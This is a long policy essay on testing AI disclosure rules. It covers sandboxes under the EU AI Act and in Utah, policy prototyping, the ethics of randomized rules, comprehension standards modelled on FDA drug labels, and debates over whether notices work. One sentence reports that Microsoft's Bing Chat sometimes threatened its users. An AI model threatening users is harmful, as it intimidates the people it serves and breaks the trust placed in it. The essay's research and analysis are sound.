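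Companies in these sandboxes develop and test AI systems under the supervision of a national authority, which advises them on meeting the Act's requirements. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines under the Act. The sandbox does not change the requirements, so twelve systems in a sandbox are twelve attempts to comply with the same rule.

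Article 60 allows companies to test high-risk systems on people outside a sandbox. The national authority must approve the test plan, and the test can last up to six months, with one extension of the same length. The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not most chatbots and image generators. A company can already compare two lawful chatbot notices without permission. Including a group that sees no notice is harder, because neither article clearly permits it now that the duty to notify is in force.

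Regulators can still learn about their own rules from sandboxes. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), national authorities must report each year to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on incidents, good practice and lessons learned, and these reports are meant to inform revisions of the rules. If several companies have trouble with the same paragraph, an authority has good reason to rewrite it. But Ruschemeier (2024), in *Thinking Outside the Box?*, argued that the Act's sandbox provisions are weak when judged by the aims of innovation and regulatory learning.

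The best-known evidence for sandboxes comes from British finance. A major study found that companies in the sandbox later raised significantly more capital than comparable companies outside it, according to The Regulatory Review. This is good evidence that joining the sandbox helps a company attract investors, who may see a regulator's attention as a sign of quality. The study does not show whether customers were better off or whether any rule improved.

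### Utah's learning laboratory

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it a "learning laboratory". The office can sign agreements that temporarily relieve a company of certain regulations while it tries out a product, according to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI*. An agreement can include restitution to harmed users and time for the company to correct a violation, according to the National Law Review. The office has signed agreements with ElizaChat, which makes a wellness app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions. A third company, Doctronic, wants to speed up prescription refills.

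The office announced the ElizaChat agreement on 2 December 2024, after talks with health providers and companies about AI in mental health care, according to TechBuzz News (2024). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* reports that the talks and the agreement helped shape H.B. 452, Utah's law on mental-health chatbots. The law requires companies to tell users that the chatbot is AI, limit advertising and not share data without authorization. A company that keeps a detailed compliance policy has a legal defense if the state takes action against it.

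Few other sandboxes have contributed to a statute. But the bill's sponsors introduced it on 10 February 2025, and it became law on 25 March, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025). The bill came ten weeks after the agreement was announced, while ElizaChat was still developing its app. Ten weeks is enough time to learn which safeguards a company will accept and which questions its lawyers ask, but not how teenagers respond to a disclosure. Utah's officials probably learned most from negotiating, which is useful preparation for writing a law but doesn't show whether the required disclosure works.

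### Policy prototyping

In policy prototyping, companies or users apply a draft rule so that its authors can find the faults before adopting it. Open Loop, a program that Meta supports, has done this in several countries. Its report *AI Transparency and Explainability* describes a trial in which 12 companies in the Asia-Pacific region applied a draft policy on AI transparency and explainability based on Singapore's guidance. Another Open Loop report, *AI Transparency & Explainability*, describes a later trial in which ten Mexican companies tried a similar draft.

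Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) collected comments on selected articles of the AI Act in June and July 2022, while the Act was still a proposal, with support from government bodies in Estonia and Malta. By Open Loop's count, 62 participants from more than 50 companies assessed whether the articles were clear and feasible. *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (Andrade and Zarra, 2023) turned the findings into six recommendations for making the Act clearer and more workable. Despite that paper's title, comments on a draft cannot show how effective the law will be.

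Andrade and Zarra both worked for Meta, which the Act regulates. Open Loop has since urged Europe to abandon what it calls a "zero-risk" model of enforcement, a change that would suit its sponsor. This matters more for some findings than for others. If a participant points out that a definition has two meanings, anyone can check the draft. But reports that a duty is too burdensome depend on who took part and what they hoped to gain, and a disinterested body might have heard something different.

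In Belgium, the Knowledge Centre Data and Society has used prototyping on the AI Act's transparency duties. The method suits these duties well at the drafting stage, because anyone who tries to write the notice soon discovers which parts of the law are unclear. The notices then have to be tested with users, as the European Commission did with its AI icons.

### Treating people differently on purpose

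Under a randomized rule, people in the same position face different law by chance. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin ridiculed "checkerboard" statutes, such as one that would make abortion a crime only for women born in even years. He objected that a legislature passing such a law must endorse a principle for half the population and reject it for the other half. Abramowicz and colleagues reply that a single principle justifies both halves of a trial, the need to find out which rule is better. In the leading American case, Judge Henry Friendly held in 1973 that equal protection does not force a state to choose between doing nothing and acting statewide.

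The reply holds only while it is uncertain which version is better, and it weakens as evidence accumulates. Once the results clearly favor one version, the regulator can't justify keeping half the public on the other, so a trial needs a rule for stopping early. It also needs someone accountable for any harm. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* lists accountability among the problems that the ethicist Stéphane Baele found neglected in randomized development projects.

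The consent objection is harder to answer for AI notices than for most rules. Article 60 requires companies to obtain informed consent from the people they test high-risk systems on, with an exception for some law enforcement uses. If a regulator applied the same standard to a test of a chatbot notice, the consent form would have to tell users what the notice is meant to tell them, that they might be talking to an AI, so the group that doesn't get the notice would learn this anyway.

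Abramowicz and colleagues argue that governments don't need individual consent for legal experiments, because they already impose untested rules on whole populations without it. They distinguish this from medicine, where a treatment invades a person's body. They add that requiring consent favors existing law. Drivers would volunteer for a trial that let them exceed the speed limit, but few would sign up for a lower limit. Similarly, companies would volunteer to drop their AI labels but decline to try hourly reminders, so regulators would test only looser rules. The opposing view, which they trace to Kant, is that the state may not use people merely as a means to knowledge. This objection is strongest when one version of a rule could hurt someone, for instance if a trial withheld a crisis message from suicidal users.

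Before a reminder rule takes effect, nobody is entitled to a reminder, so a trial gives reminders to one group without taking anything from the other. In New York, where the rule already applies, a control group would have to lose a protection the legislature has granted.

The public may still dislike trying a rule on part of the market first. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people, each of whom rated a single decision on a scale from 1, very inappropriate, to 5, very appropriate. In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Printing it on their badges scored 3.93 on average, and hanging it on posters scored 4.35. Assigning patients at random to badge-wearing doctors or rooms with posters scored only 2.74, although every patient would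 have been treated under one of the two popular policies.

Doctors and nurses reacted much as the public did. The researchers coded participants' comments in four studies. Among those who judged the experiments, 18% complained about missing consent or notice, and 24% about treating people as guinea pigs. Almost nobody raised these complaints about a policy imposed on everyone, even though it involved no consent either.

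Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, found a flaw in the comparison. Suppose 10% of people dislike a text label on AI images and a different 10% dislike an icon. Then 20% will dislike a trial of both, without any of them minding experiments. The figures that Meyer and colleagues published for seven non-medical scenarios fit this explanation:

| Scenario | Objected to policy A | Objected to policy B | A and B added together | Objected to the experiment |
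|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Health worker recruitment | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Teacher well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

The experiment drew more objections than the two policies combined only for poverty relief, and then by a fraction of a point. The sums are somewhat too high because some people would object to both policies. Dietvorst and colleagues corrected for this by asking 99 new participants to rate both policies in each scenario. They estimated an average rating of 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the policy each person liked less, so the aversion to experiments disappeared.

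Their correction leaves out the hospital checklist and a scenario in which a doctor assigns patients to one of two blood-pressure drugs. They thought both scenarios were badly designed, because a director who knows of two life-saving reminders but gives each patient only one seems negligent. This objection is less convincing for the drugs. Only 4% of participants said that one drug might be better or that the trial treated patients unequally, yet participants still rated the experiment far below either drug.

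A later group led by Nina Mažar ran one direct replication and six variations and concluded that experiment aversion was neither general nor robust (*Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, IAST, 2023). Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) answered in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the direct replication had reproduced the effect perfectly. The aversion seems to be real in some medical settings and doubtful elsewhere. A trial of two AI notices that most people would accept should therefore meet less resistance than a trial in which one option looks careless.

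Politicians may be a bigger obstacle to gradual rollouts than the public. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies found it easier to roll out a program with uncertain effects on a large scale than to introduce it gradually so that researchers could study it. The agencies said this was partly because policymakers wanted to show that they could act, and partly because policymakers feared that voters would not accept randomization.

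## The case for requiring understanding instead of fixed wording

Whether regulators test a notice on a panel or on part of the market, they usually end up with a text that every company has to copy. Lauren Willis, a law professor, wants regulators to rely less on such texts. In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), she proposed that the law set the share of a company's customers who must understand a key fact. The company would choose how to reach that share and pay to prove that it had.

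Her main example is the overdraft fee that American banks charge when a card payment takes an account below zero. A rule might require that at least 80% of the people who pay the fee knew about it and its amount when they decided to make the payment. Auditors would question a random sample of customers who had just paid it. A bank that fell short might have to refund some of the fees, while one that beat the target could wait longer for its next test.

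Willis favors this approach because companies can undermine any fixed text or procedure, as many websites have done with cookie banners. US regulators barred banks from charging overdraft fees on debit card and cash machine transactions unless the customer opted in. *Customer Confusion Audits* (Willis, Hastak and King, 2018), a report for Australia's financial regulator, describes how many banks then confused and harassed customers into opting in. It also describes an experiment in which a new mortgage form helped people in a quiet room tell a fixed-rate loan from an adjustable one, but the improvement disappeared when the experimenter made small talk.

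Companies can also redesign a screen much faster than a regulator can amend a rule. *Is time up for mandated disclosure?* (Willis, 2019) quotes the head of the bank Capital One, who called the credit card business a "scientific laboratory" that runs thousands of experiments. Willis wants companies to use that skill to explain their products. In one study that Willis and colleagues cite, adding a slider that calculated the fee for moving a debt to a new credit card raised the share of people who knew they would pay a fee from about a third to nearly three-fifths.

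Under a rule that requires understanding, a company that cannot explain its product well enough would have to simplify it. Suppose half of a chatbot's users know they are talking to an AI, and the best available sentence raises that share to 55%. If the rule requires 80%, the company would have to change the chatbot itself, perhaps by dropping its human name and photograph, which a pretest of the wording would not force it to do.

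Willis proposes suitability standards for cases where understanding is too costly or irrelevant. These standards measure whether people use a product in a way that suits their circumstances. New York's three-hour reminder may be such a case, because it is meant to interrupt attachment and every company might pass a test of understanding on the first day.

The United States tried something similar in the 1970s. The Federal Trade Commission charged the maker of Hawaiian Punch with misleading people about how much fruit juice the drink contained. In a 1973 settlement, the company agreed to keep educating consumers until 67% of all fruit-drink consumers, 80% of prospective customers, or 95% of recent buyers knew that the drink was less than 20% juice. The company put the juice content on the package, but it took ten years to reach the 67% target, and even then only about 70% of recent buyers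 knew the drink was less than 20% juice. Willis replies that the company had little reason to hurry. Her proposal therefore depends heavily on the penalties.

### Nonprescription drugs

When a company wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require the company to show that people understand the label and use the drug correctly, because buyers will have only the label to guide them.

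The company usually begins with a label-comprehension study, which FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) describes. Before the study starts, the company lists the most important messages, such as the dose and who must not take the drug, and sets a target rate of correct answers for each. The targets are higher where a mistake would do more harm. The company then recruits a varied group that includes people with weak reading skills, whom it identifies with a reading test because years of schooling are a poor guide. Participants can look back at the label while they answer questions about invented cases, such as whether a pregnant woman may take the drug. The company meets a target only if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of correct answers is above it.

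In a self-selection study, people then decide whether the drug is right for them, given their own medical history. In an actual-use study, they take it for a time without supervision. FDA warns that comprehension results do not predict behavior, so a company that passes the comprehension study may still fail the actual-use study.

Opill, a daily birth control pill, went through all of these. People who have or have had breast cancer should not take it. Researchers showed the label to 206 of them, and 95% correctly decided against the pill, according to *Decisional Memorandum* (Murry, 2023), by a senior FDA official. The confidence interval ran from 91% to 97%, so even its lower limit was above 90%, which is typically the target for critical messages (FDA, 2023). In the main comprehension study, more than 90% of participants understood that they should take the pill at the same time every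 day.

In the actual-use study, participants recorded their tablets in an electronic diary, and 30% reported taking more tablets than they had received. Neither the company nor FDA's inspectors could establish why. Murry thought most of these people had probably over-reported, perhaps because the diary was confusing or because the study paid them. FDA still approved the pill in 2023 because it judged that the benefit of preventing unintended pregnancies outweighed the risks. Companies have run these studies for years under close supervision, so an AI regulator with no such experience should expect similar trouble.

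People can also understand each message on a label better than they understand all of them together. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, reports FDA's test of a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, on 710 people. Nearly 96% could recognize a suspected overdose, 98% knew to give the first dose, and 90% knew to call emergency services immediately, but only 81% got the whole sequence right. The same could happen with an AI notice that tells users that they are talking to a machine, that it makes mistakes, and how they can reach a person.

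Understanding may not last either. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* reports that 91% of participants in a comprehension study of the heartburn drug omeprazole understood that they should take it for 14 days. But Willis notes that many people take drugs of this type for far longer, and that none of the actual-use studies behind omeprazole's approval ran for more than four weeks. She also cites research showing that advertisements stop explaining a drug's specific risks once it no longer needs a prescription. She would therefore repeat the tests after approval, on people who had bought the drug.

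### The UK's Consumer Duty

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies a looser version of the idea to banks, insurers and other financial companies. Its Consumer Duty requires them to help retail customers make properly informed decisions. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty* applies the rules on understanding to every company that helps produce, approve or distribute communications to those customers, even if the company never deals with them directly.

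The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026) describes good testing. A company uses complaints, call recordings and website data to find where customers get stuck, then tests a new version of the communication on some customers. After launch, it checks whether understanding improved, and revises again if it did not. One company tested all its new product communications on vulnerable customers and redrafted them until the customers correctly recalled at least 80% of the key points.

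The company chose that 80% target itself. The FCA sets no pass mark, and most companies do not need its approval before they change a letter or a screen. The results are uneven. The FCA surveyed 38 companies in September 2025 and found that some said they had tested their communications but offered little evidence. Several treated sales figures or a lack of complaints as proof that customers understood, although a customer who has misunderstood a fee may not know there is anything to complain about. A company that must test but has no required score has little reason to look for misunderstandings.

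### An 80% standard for a chatbot notice

Suppose a regulator requires that 80% of the people who use a company's customer-service chatbot know that an AI is writing the replies. Willis wants customers to know a fact while they can still act on it, so the tester should ask users during the chat, before they accept what the chatbot offers.

The regulator also has to decide what counts as confusion. If 78% of users answer "a computer program", 12% "don't know" and 10% "a person", the company fails a rule that requires users to know they are dealing with a program, but passes one that only limits false beliefs to 20% of users. Willis and colleagues list this choice among the decisions a regulator must make before testing starts.

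The company then draws a random sample of its users. A result above 80% is not enough, because a lucky sample can exceed the true figure. Under FDA's rule, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval must be above 80%. That limit is approximately

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of people questioned. If 328 out of 400 users answer correctly, p is 82% and the lower limit is about 78%, so the company fails. It needs 335 correct answers. The sample size affects how far above 80% a company has to score, and how often a company that deserves to pass will do so:

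| Users questioned | Correct answers needed | Chance of passing if 85% of all users understand |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 (87.0%) | 35% |
| 400 | 335 (83.8%) | 78% |
| 1,600 | 1,311 (81.9%) | over 99% |

The test doesn't need a control group, because the regulator only needs to know whether users understand, not whether the notice caused them to. If nearly everyone already knew that such chats were automated, a company could pass with no notice.

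The confidence interval allows for chance but not for a badly chosen sample. Suppose 60% of a company's users are regulars, of whom 90% understand, and the other 40% are occasional users, of whom 60% understand. Overall, 78% understand, so the company should fail. But if it sends the questionnaire to its mailing list, and nine out of ten people who reply are regulars, about 87% of the answers will be correct. With 400 replies, the interval runs from about 84% to 90%, and the company passes comfortably. Questioning more people from the same list would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

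An easy question can do the same. If the tester asks "Were you talking to an AI, yes or no?", people who have no idea will guess right about half the time. When 70% of users know the answer and the rest guess, 85% of the answers are correct. A company testing 400 users would probably pass, even though the true figure is ten points below the standard. FDA tells drug companies to follow such questions with "Why did you say that?" and to include "I don't know" as an answer in multiple-choice questions.

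The question may also give the answer away, since anyone who gets a survey about AI will suspect that AI was involved. Willis recommends control questions, for which the expected answer is wrong. A company that uses both chatbots and human agents could ask customers who had talked to a person the same question. If many of them also answered "a computer program", the high score among chatbot users would be weak evidence that those users had understood.

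### A common mark, small companies and paid testers

A performance standard could leave the public without a uniform symbol. The EU's common icon is meant to let people who have seen it on many websites recognize it on the next one. If ten companies invent ten symbols, each may pass a test on its own customers, but newcomers will have to learn a different symbol on every site.

Willis accepts that disclosure rules help people by standardizing information, and she wants performance standards to supplement them. The FDA already combines the two. It expects drug companies to use its standard Drug Facts format, and a company that departs from it should give reasons and test its version against the standard one. An AI regulator could require both a common icon and 80% understanding, and let each company choose the icon's size, position and accompanying text. This would work better for chatbots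 than for deepfakes. A chatbot company can question its own users, but someone who posts a labeled video doesn't know who will see it, so platforms would have to do the testing.

Testing is harder for small companies. A company with a million users can question 1,600 of them, but a company with 2,000 users would need to question about 890 to get an equally precise result. The FCA lets small companies test in proportion to their size, and it praises one that phoned three to five customers every two weeks. Such calls can reveal a confusing sentence, but they can't show that 80% of customers understand. Willis would have the regulator pay for small companies' tests or exempt those companies from testing. The regulator could also let them use wording it has already tested, much as US banks can rely on a model privacy notice.

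The most serious objection is that a company paying for a test has an incentive to seek a pass. Willis proposes that companies pay accredited testers whom the regulator assigns at random, so that no tester depends on pleasing a client. Before 1994, US housing authorities similarly assigned home appraisers in rotation. Willis's testers would question actual customers, and regulators would interview a few of those customers in depth to see whether correct answers reflected real understanding.

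Companies might still teach customers the answers. Willis doesn't mind if that leaves them better informed, but she compares coaching that doesn't improve understanding to factories building taller smokestacks so that monitors on the ground recorded less pollution. Regulators changed the calculation, and she expects that they would have to keep revising comprehension tests too. A company could also raise its score by turning away people who answer wrongly, which would hurt customers who read poorly or dislike tests.

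Willis concedes that all this would probably cost regulators more than writing and enforcing disclosure rules. Her argument assumes that the benefits would often be worth it, but there is little direct evidence for this. She suggests starting with companies that have already deceived people. In 2009, the FTC accused the retailer Sears of hiding the extent of its software's tracking on the 75th line of a scrolling disclosure. The settlement specified when and how Sears must disclose such tracking in future. Willis would have made Sears prove, through independent tests on a random sample of users, that users generally knew what it was collecting.

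## Two objections to testing first: delay, and doubt about disclosure itself

Two groups of critics think regulators shouldn't have to test a notice before requiring it, for nearly opposite reasons. Some want rules now and suspect that demanding evidence mostly helps companies that would prefer no rules. Others believe that notices hardly ever work, so testing several wordings is unlikely to find an effective one.

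### Evidence as a reason to wait

The objection about delay grew out of arguments over the most powerful AI models, not over labels. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for such models, and called for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". The same year, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before committing heavily to a policy.

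Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence favors the companies, because they hold much of the evidence. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Casper and colleagues added that some harms are much harder to measure than others, so a government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect the harder ones.

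They also point to the tobacco industry, which used calls for more research to put off regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign of denial and later broke with it. He called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues saw a similar danger in AI. They noted that five of the seventeen researchers, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article didn't mention.

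These arguments apply more to some tests of notices than to others. A regulator can test the wording of a chatbot notice on an online panel without asking any company for data. But only the company knows how long its users talk to its companion chatbot and what they do after repeated reminders. If a regulator must prove that reminders reduce attachment before requiring them, companies can block the rule by withholding their records.

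Even a regulator's own tests can miss effects that are slow or hard to measure. A ten-minute questionnaire can show whether people noticed an AI label, but not whether several years of labels have made them doubt genuine photographs. A regulator who adopts only rules that pretests support will tend to choose those with quick, easily measured effects.

### Where the two sides agree

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with an AI system, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. They argue that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to quickly adopt process rules such as registration, record-keeping and incident reporting, because these produce the missing evidence.

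One of their arguments for such duties also applies to user tests. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, since plaintiffs could use the documents in court. A chatbot company that surveys its users and finds that a third of them think they are talking to a person has created such a document. Unless the law requires the survey, the company has a good reason not to run it.

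The seventeen researchers have since taken a similar position. With three new co-authors, they wrote in 2025 that industries had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation, also citing tobacco as an example. They asked governments to make AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, to monitor harms after release, and to protect outside researchers from legal action. They also favored agreeing in advance on which evidence should trigger which response, as a regulator does when it publishes a decision rule before an experiment. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence a government needs before it adopts a restrictive rule.

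Casper and colleagues include AI labels in their list of 15 measures that governments could adopt without waiting. The measure covers metadata, watermarks and notices, and its stated purpose is to help investigators trace content. A machine-readable mark serves that purpose even if no viewer sees it, because researchers can count the marked files. A visible label works mainly through its effect on viewers, so the argument that labels produce evidence supports it much less. Visible labels may be easy enough to adopt anyway, but only if they do no harm, and people may believe a fake is real because it has no label.

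### Adopting now and revising later

People who want a rule now usually accept that it may need correcting. Lawmakers can provide for that in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts. A review date requires officials to look at the rule by a certain day, but the rule stays if they do nothing. A sunset clause ends the rule on a certain day unless lawmakers renew it, so its supporters have to make their case again. An evaluation duty requires someone to collect data but doesn't require anyone to use it.

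The European Commission says the AI Office must review the EU's code of practice on labeling at least every two years. The code came out on 10 June 2026, so the first review should take place by June 2028. The AI Office may then propose updates, such as replacing an icon that nobody notices, but only EU lawmakers could drop the duty to label, which is in the AI Act itself.

To judge in the review whether labels helped, the AI Office would also have to know how often Europeans mistook deepfakes for real recordings before the duty began in August 2026. Researchers can't go back and collect that figure, and even the grace period for AI systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026.

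Utah's AI Policy Act, which took effect on 1 May 2024, required professionals such as accountants and nurses to tell clients when they were dealing with generative AI. Under a sunset clause, it would have expired on 7 May 2025. Before that date, legislators limited the duty to cases where someone asks directly or the interaction is "high-risk", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved the expiry date to 1 July 2027. The clause forced a decision within a year, but that is a short time to learn how clients respond to a notice, and the clause itself produced no evidence.

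American lending notices have a less encouraging history. Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968 and simplified its notices 12 years later because people found them obscure. Bubb (2015) recounts in *TMI?* that reformers made the same complaint after the financial crisis. The next correction came about 30 years after the first.

Bubb describes a ratchet in which lawmakers add a notice whenever a new problem comes up, because they regard notices as harmless at worst, and few people campaign to remove old ones. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in their research review *Disclosure*, add that notices come from many federal, state and local bodies, so it is hard for anyone to reduce their number. Companies may also resist changes, because they must rebuild their systems for each revision.

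These cases don't show how often governments revise their rules in general, and Utah's lawmakers did cut back a notice. But the cases suggest that a promise to revise does little good unless the law specifies who will measure the rule's effect, against what baseline, and what happens if nobody does.

### The case against notices

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, oppose mandated disclosure itself, the legal duty to tell people something through a label, warning or notice. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred such duties. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) surveys the evidence on whether these duties work.

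Much of that evidence is about people not reading disclosures. One group of researchers found that roughly 1 in 1,000 online shoppers opened the contract terms before agreeing to them. Those who did spent a median of 29 seconds there, enough time to read fewer than 150 of the roughly 2,000 words. A software company hid an offer of $1,000 in its license agreement, and nobody claimed the money until four months and 3,000 downloads later.

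Other studies suggest that even people who receive a great deal of help still understand little. In one, researchers mailed patients information about how their health plans paid doctors, then phoned to quiz them and repeat it. The patients learned a lot, but most still couldn't answer more than half of the questions. Gains can also fade. After some US states required special notices about breast cancer surgery, use of the less drastic operation rose slightly, but the increase lasted only 3 to 12 months.

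Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that better drafting won't solve the problems with disclosure. A disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them honestly, and readers notice, understand and use them. Even then, it has to compete with every other disclosure. The two call this the accumulation problem.

A pretest of one notice can easily miss the combined burden of many. Suppose a person sees 60 notices a day and each takes 20 seconds to read. Reading them all would take 20 minutes a day, and hardly anyone would do that. A participant in an experiment sees one notice, reads it for 20 seconds and answers questions about it correctly. If 60 regulators each ran such a test, all 60 notices could pass.

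An ignored notice can also do damage. Courts can strike out an oppressive contract term partly because the company hid it, but a company that gave the required notice can argue that it hid nothing. Lawmakers may think the notice has solved the problem and stop looking for a better remedy. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) want lawmakers to decide which problems need a real regulatory response and what would help. California's new cap on children's chatbot sessions, which replaces a three-hour reminder, is the kind of change they recommend.

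Research on credit cards offers some support for this advice. A 2009 US law made card companies show customers how much they would save by paying off their balance in 36 months. Loewenstein and colleagues report that economists who studied 150 million accounts found this notice saved borrowers about $74 million a year. The same law's wider package of requirements saved borrowers $20.8 billion a year, about 280 times as much. The comparison is imperfect because the package included some other disclosures, and the economists did not separate their effects.

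Ben-Shahar has also tested whether simpler notices work. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Ben-Shahar and Chilton compared the techniques that experts recommend for privacy notices, including a box that warns people about the least expected terms. None of the techniques informed respondents better or changed their behavior, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). The two professors knew that readers might distrust a result that matched the professors' own beliefs, so they circulated a draft before collecting the data, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*.

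The experiment on bank privacy notices found that a better layout helped, but the interviewers handed participants the notices. It therefore did not test whether people would choose to look at them, and most notices fail because people don't.

### Why an AI label might be different

Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that very simple information sometimes works. Los Angeles County puts hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and the grades seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to improve. Diners know that an A is better than a C. An AI label is about as short, but someone who reads "AI-generated" on a picture of a flood still doesn't know whether the flood happened.

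Labels may also become too common to attract attention. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, compares them to cookie banners, which many people accept without reading. He still wants regulators to keep labels, and to require independent testers to measure how many people can explain them and how many wrongly trust unlabeled items. The testers would repeat the tests whenever a platform redesigns its feed, because a new layout can hide a label that people used to see.

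Bubb also thinks Ben-Shahar and Schneider go too far in concluding that lawmakers should abandon mandatory disclosure. He would rather researchers find out which disclosures work. He adds that their main argument is about notices meant to help people reason carefully, whereas some notices are meant to steer people through quick, intuitive reactions. New York's three-hour reminder, which is meant to interrupt a mood, may be of the second kind.

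### Notices that change companies

Loewenstein and two colleagues reply differently. They concede that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive it, but argue that it can still change the companies that have to disclose. Sunstein, one of the three, had earlier written the White House guidance on testing disclosures.

Calorie counts on menus are their main example. Most studies find that the counts have little or no effect on what customers order. Yet researchers found that from 2005 to 2011, five fast-food chains in places that required the counts added more healthy main dishes than four chains elsewhere. The improvement was limited, since average calories per main dish changed no differently in the two groups. Appliance makers also responded strongly to energy labels, though the labels seem to have had a weak effect on shoppers. In the EU, so many products earned an A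 that regulators had to add A+ and A++.

Loewenstein and colleagues call this the telltale heart effect, after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. Companies may feel guilty about what they disclose, or overestimate how many customers are looking. Loewenstein and colleagues note that if companies overestimate, the effect could wear off as they learn that few customers care.

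Disclosure can also make companies behave worse. In experiments by Loewenstein and two colleagues, requiring advisers to reveal a financial interest in misleading people left the advisers better off and the people they advised worse off. The advisers apparently felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate. A chatbot company might likewise feel free to make its chatbot as charming as it likes once it has told users they are talking to a machine.

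Ben-Shahar (2017) predicted in testimony to Congress that simplified privacy disclosures would have no effect on consumers or on the companies that collect their data.

### What each side expects an experiment to find

If the objection about delay is right, many pretests will be inconclusive, and companies' own tests will favor the status quo. In the example test of a chatbot notice, a sentence with half the desired effect often leaves the regulator undecided, and a company opposed to the rule can present that result as a reason to do nothing. A regulator can guard against this by announcing beforehand that it will adopt a cheap notice if the evidence is unclear. It could check for bias in companies' tests by having an independent team repeat one.

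Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument predicts that a notice will do well when tested on its own and fail in ordinary use. Researchers could test this by giving one group no notice, another the notice alone, and a third the same notice after ten others, as on a normal day online. If the skeptics are right, most of the gain seen in the second group will disappear in the third, and the rest will be gone within a year. They would also expect educated people to gain the most. The CFPB's mortgage forms helped inexperienced borrowers as much as experienced ones, but that result doesn't show whether education makes a difference.

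If Loewenstein and colleagues are right, an experiment that randomly assigns users may find no benefit even if the rule would do good, because the benefit comes from companies changing their products. They recommend randomized field experiments before a full public rollout of a disclosure, but acknowledge that small trials reveal little about how companies will react. So finding no benefit among users would be consistent with both their view and Ben-Shahar's.

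Telling the two apart would require comparing companies, and there are too few large makers of companion chatbots for a convincing randomized trial. Researchers could instead compare products in places with and without a rule, as the menu study did. But Irfan notes that platforms rarely build separate products for each jurisdiction. If a company redesigned its chatbot for New York and released the same version in other states, the comparison would show no effect.

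## What experiments on AI labels found

A pretest is worthwhile when it reveals something the rule's drafters would not have guessed. AI labels are a good case for checking whether pretests do this, because researchers have run many randomized experiments on them and often recorded their expectations beforehand. If a result surprised those researchers, the drafters would probably have guessed wrong too.

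### Disclaimers on political ads

By June 2026, more than 30 US states had passed laws on AI or deepfakes in political ads, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Some require a disclaimer on deceptive uses of AI, some require one on every use, and some ban deceptive uses. *Influence of design elements and disclaimers on user assessment*, a UNC recruitment page for research on these disclaimers, noted that governments had begun to require them although experiments on their effects were lacking.

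In 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen led a New York University team that tested the wording of disclaimers required by two state laws. Michigan's disclaimer applies only to deceptive ads. It states that someone used technology to alter the video and that it shows words or actions "that did not occur". Florida's applies to every use of generative AI and states that the video "was created in whole or in part" with it.

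Brennen described the experiment to McCarty Carino (2024) for *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*. Participants watched two online ads for invented candidates in invented county commission races, set in real districts. The ads carried Michigan's disclaimer, Florida's disclaimer or none, and seemed to come from a Republican, a Democrat or a candidate with no clear party. Participants then rated the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness and the ad's accuracy, and said whether they would share, like or flag it on social media. About a thousand people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

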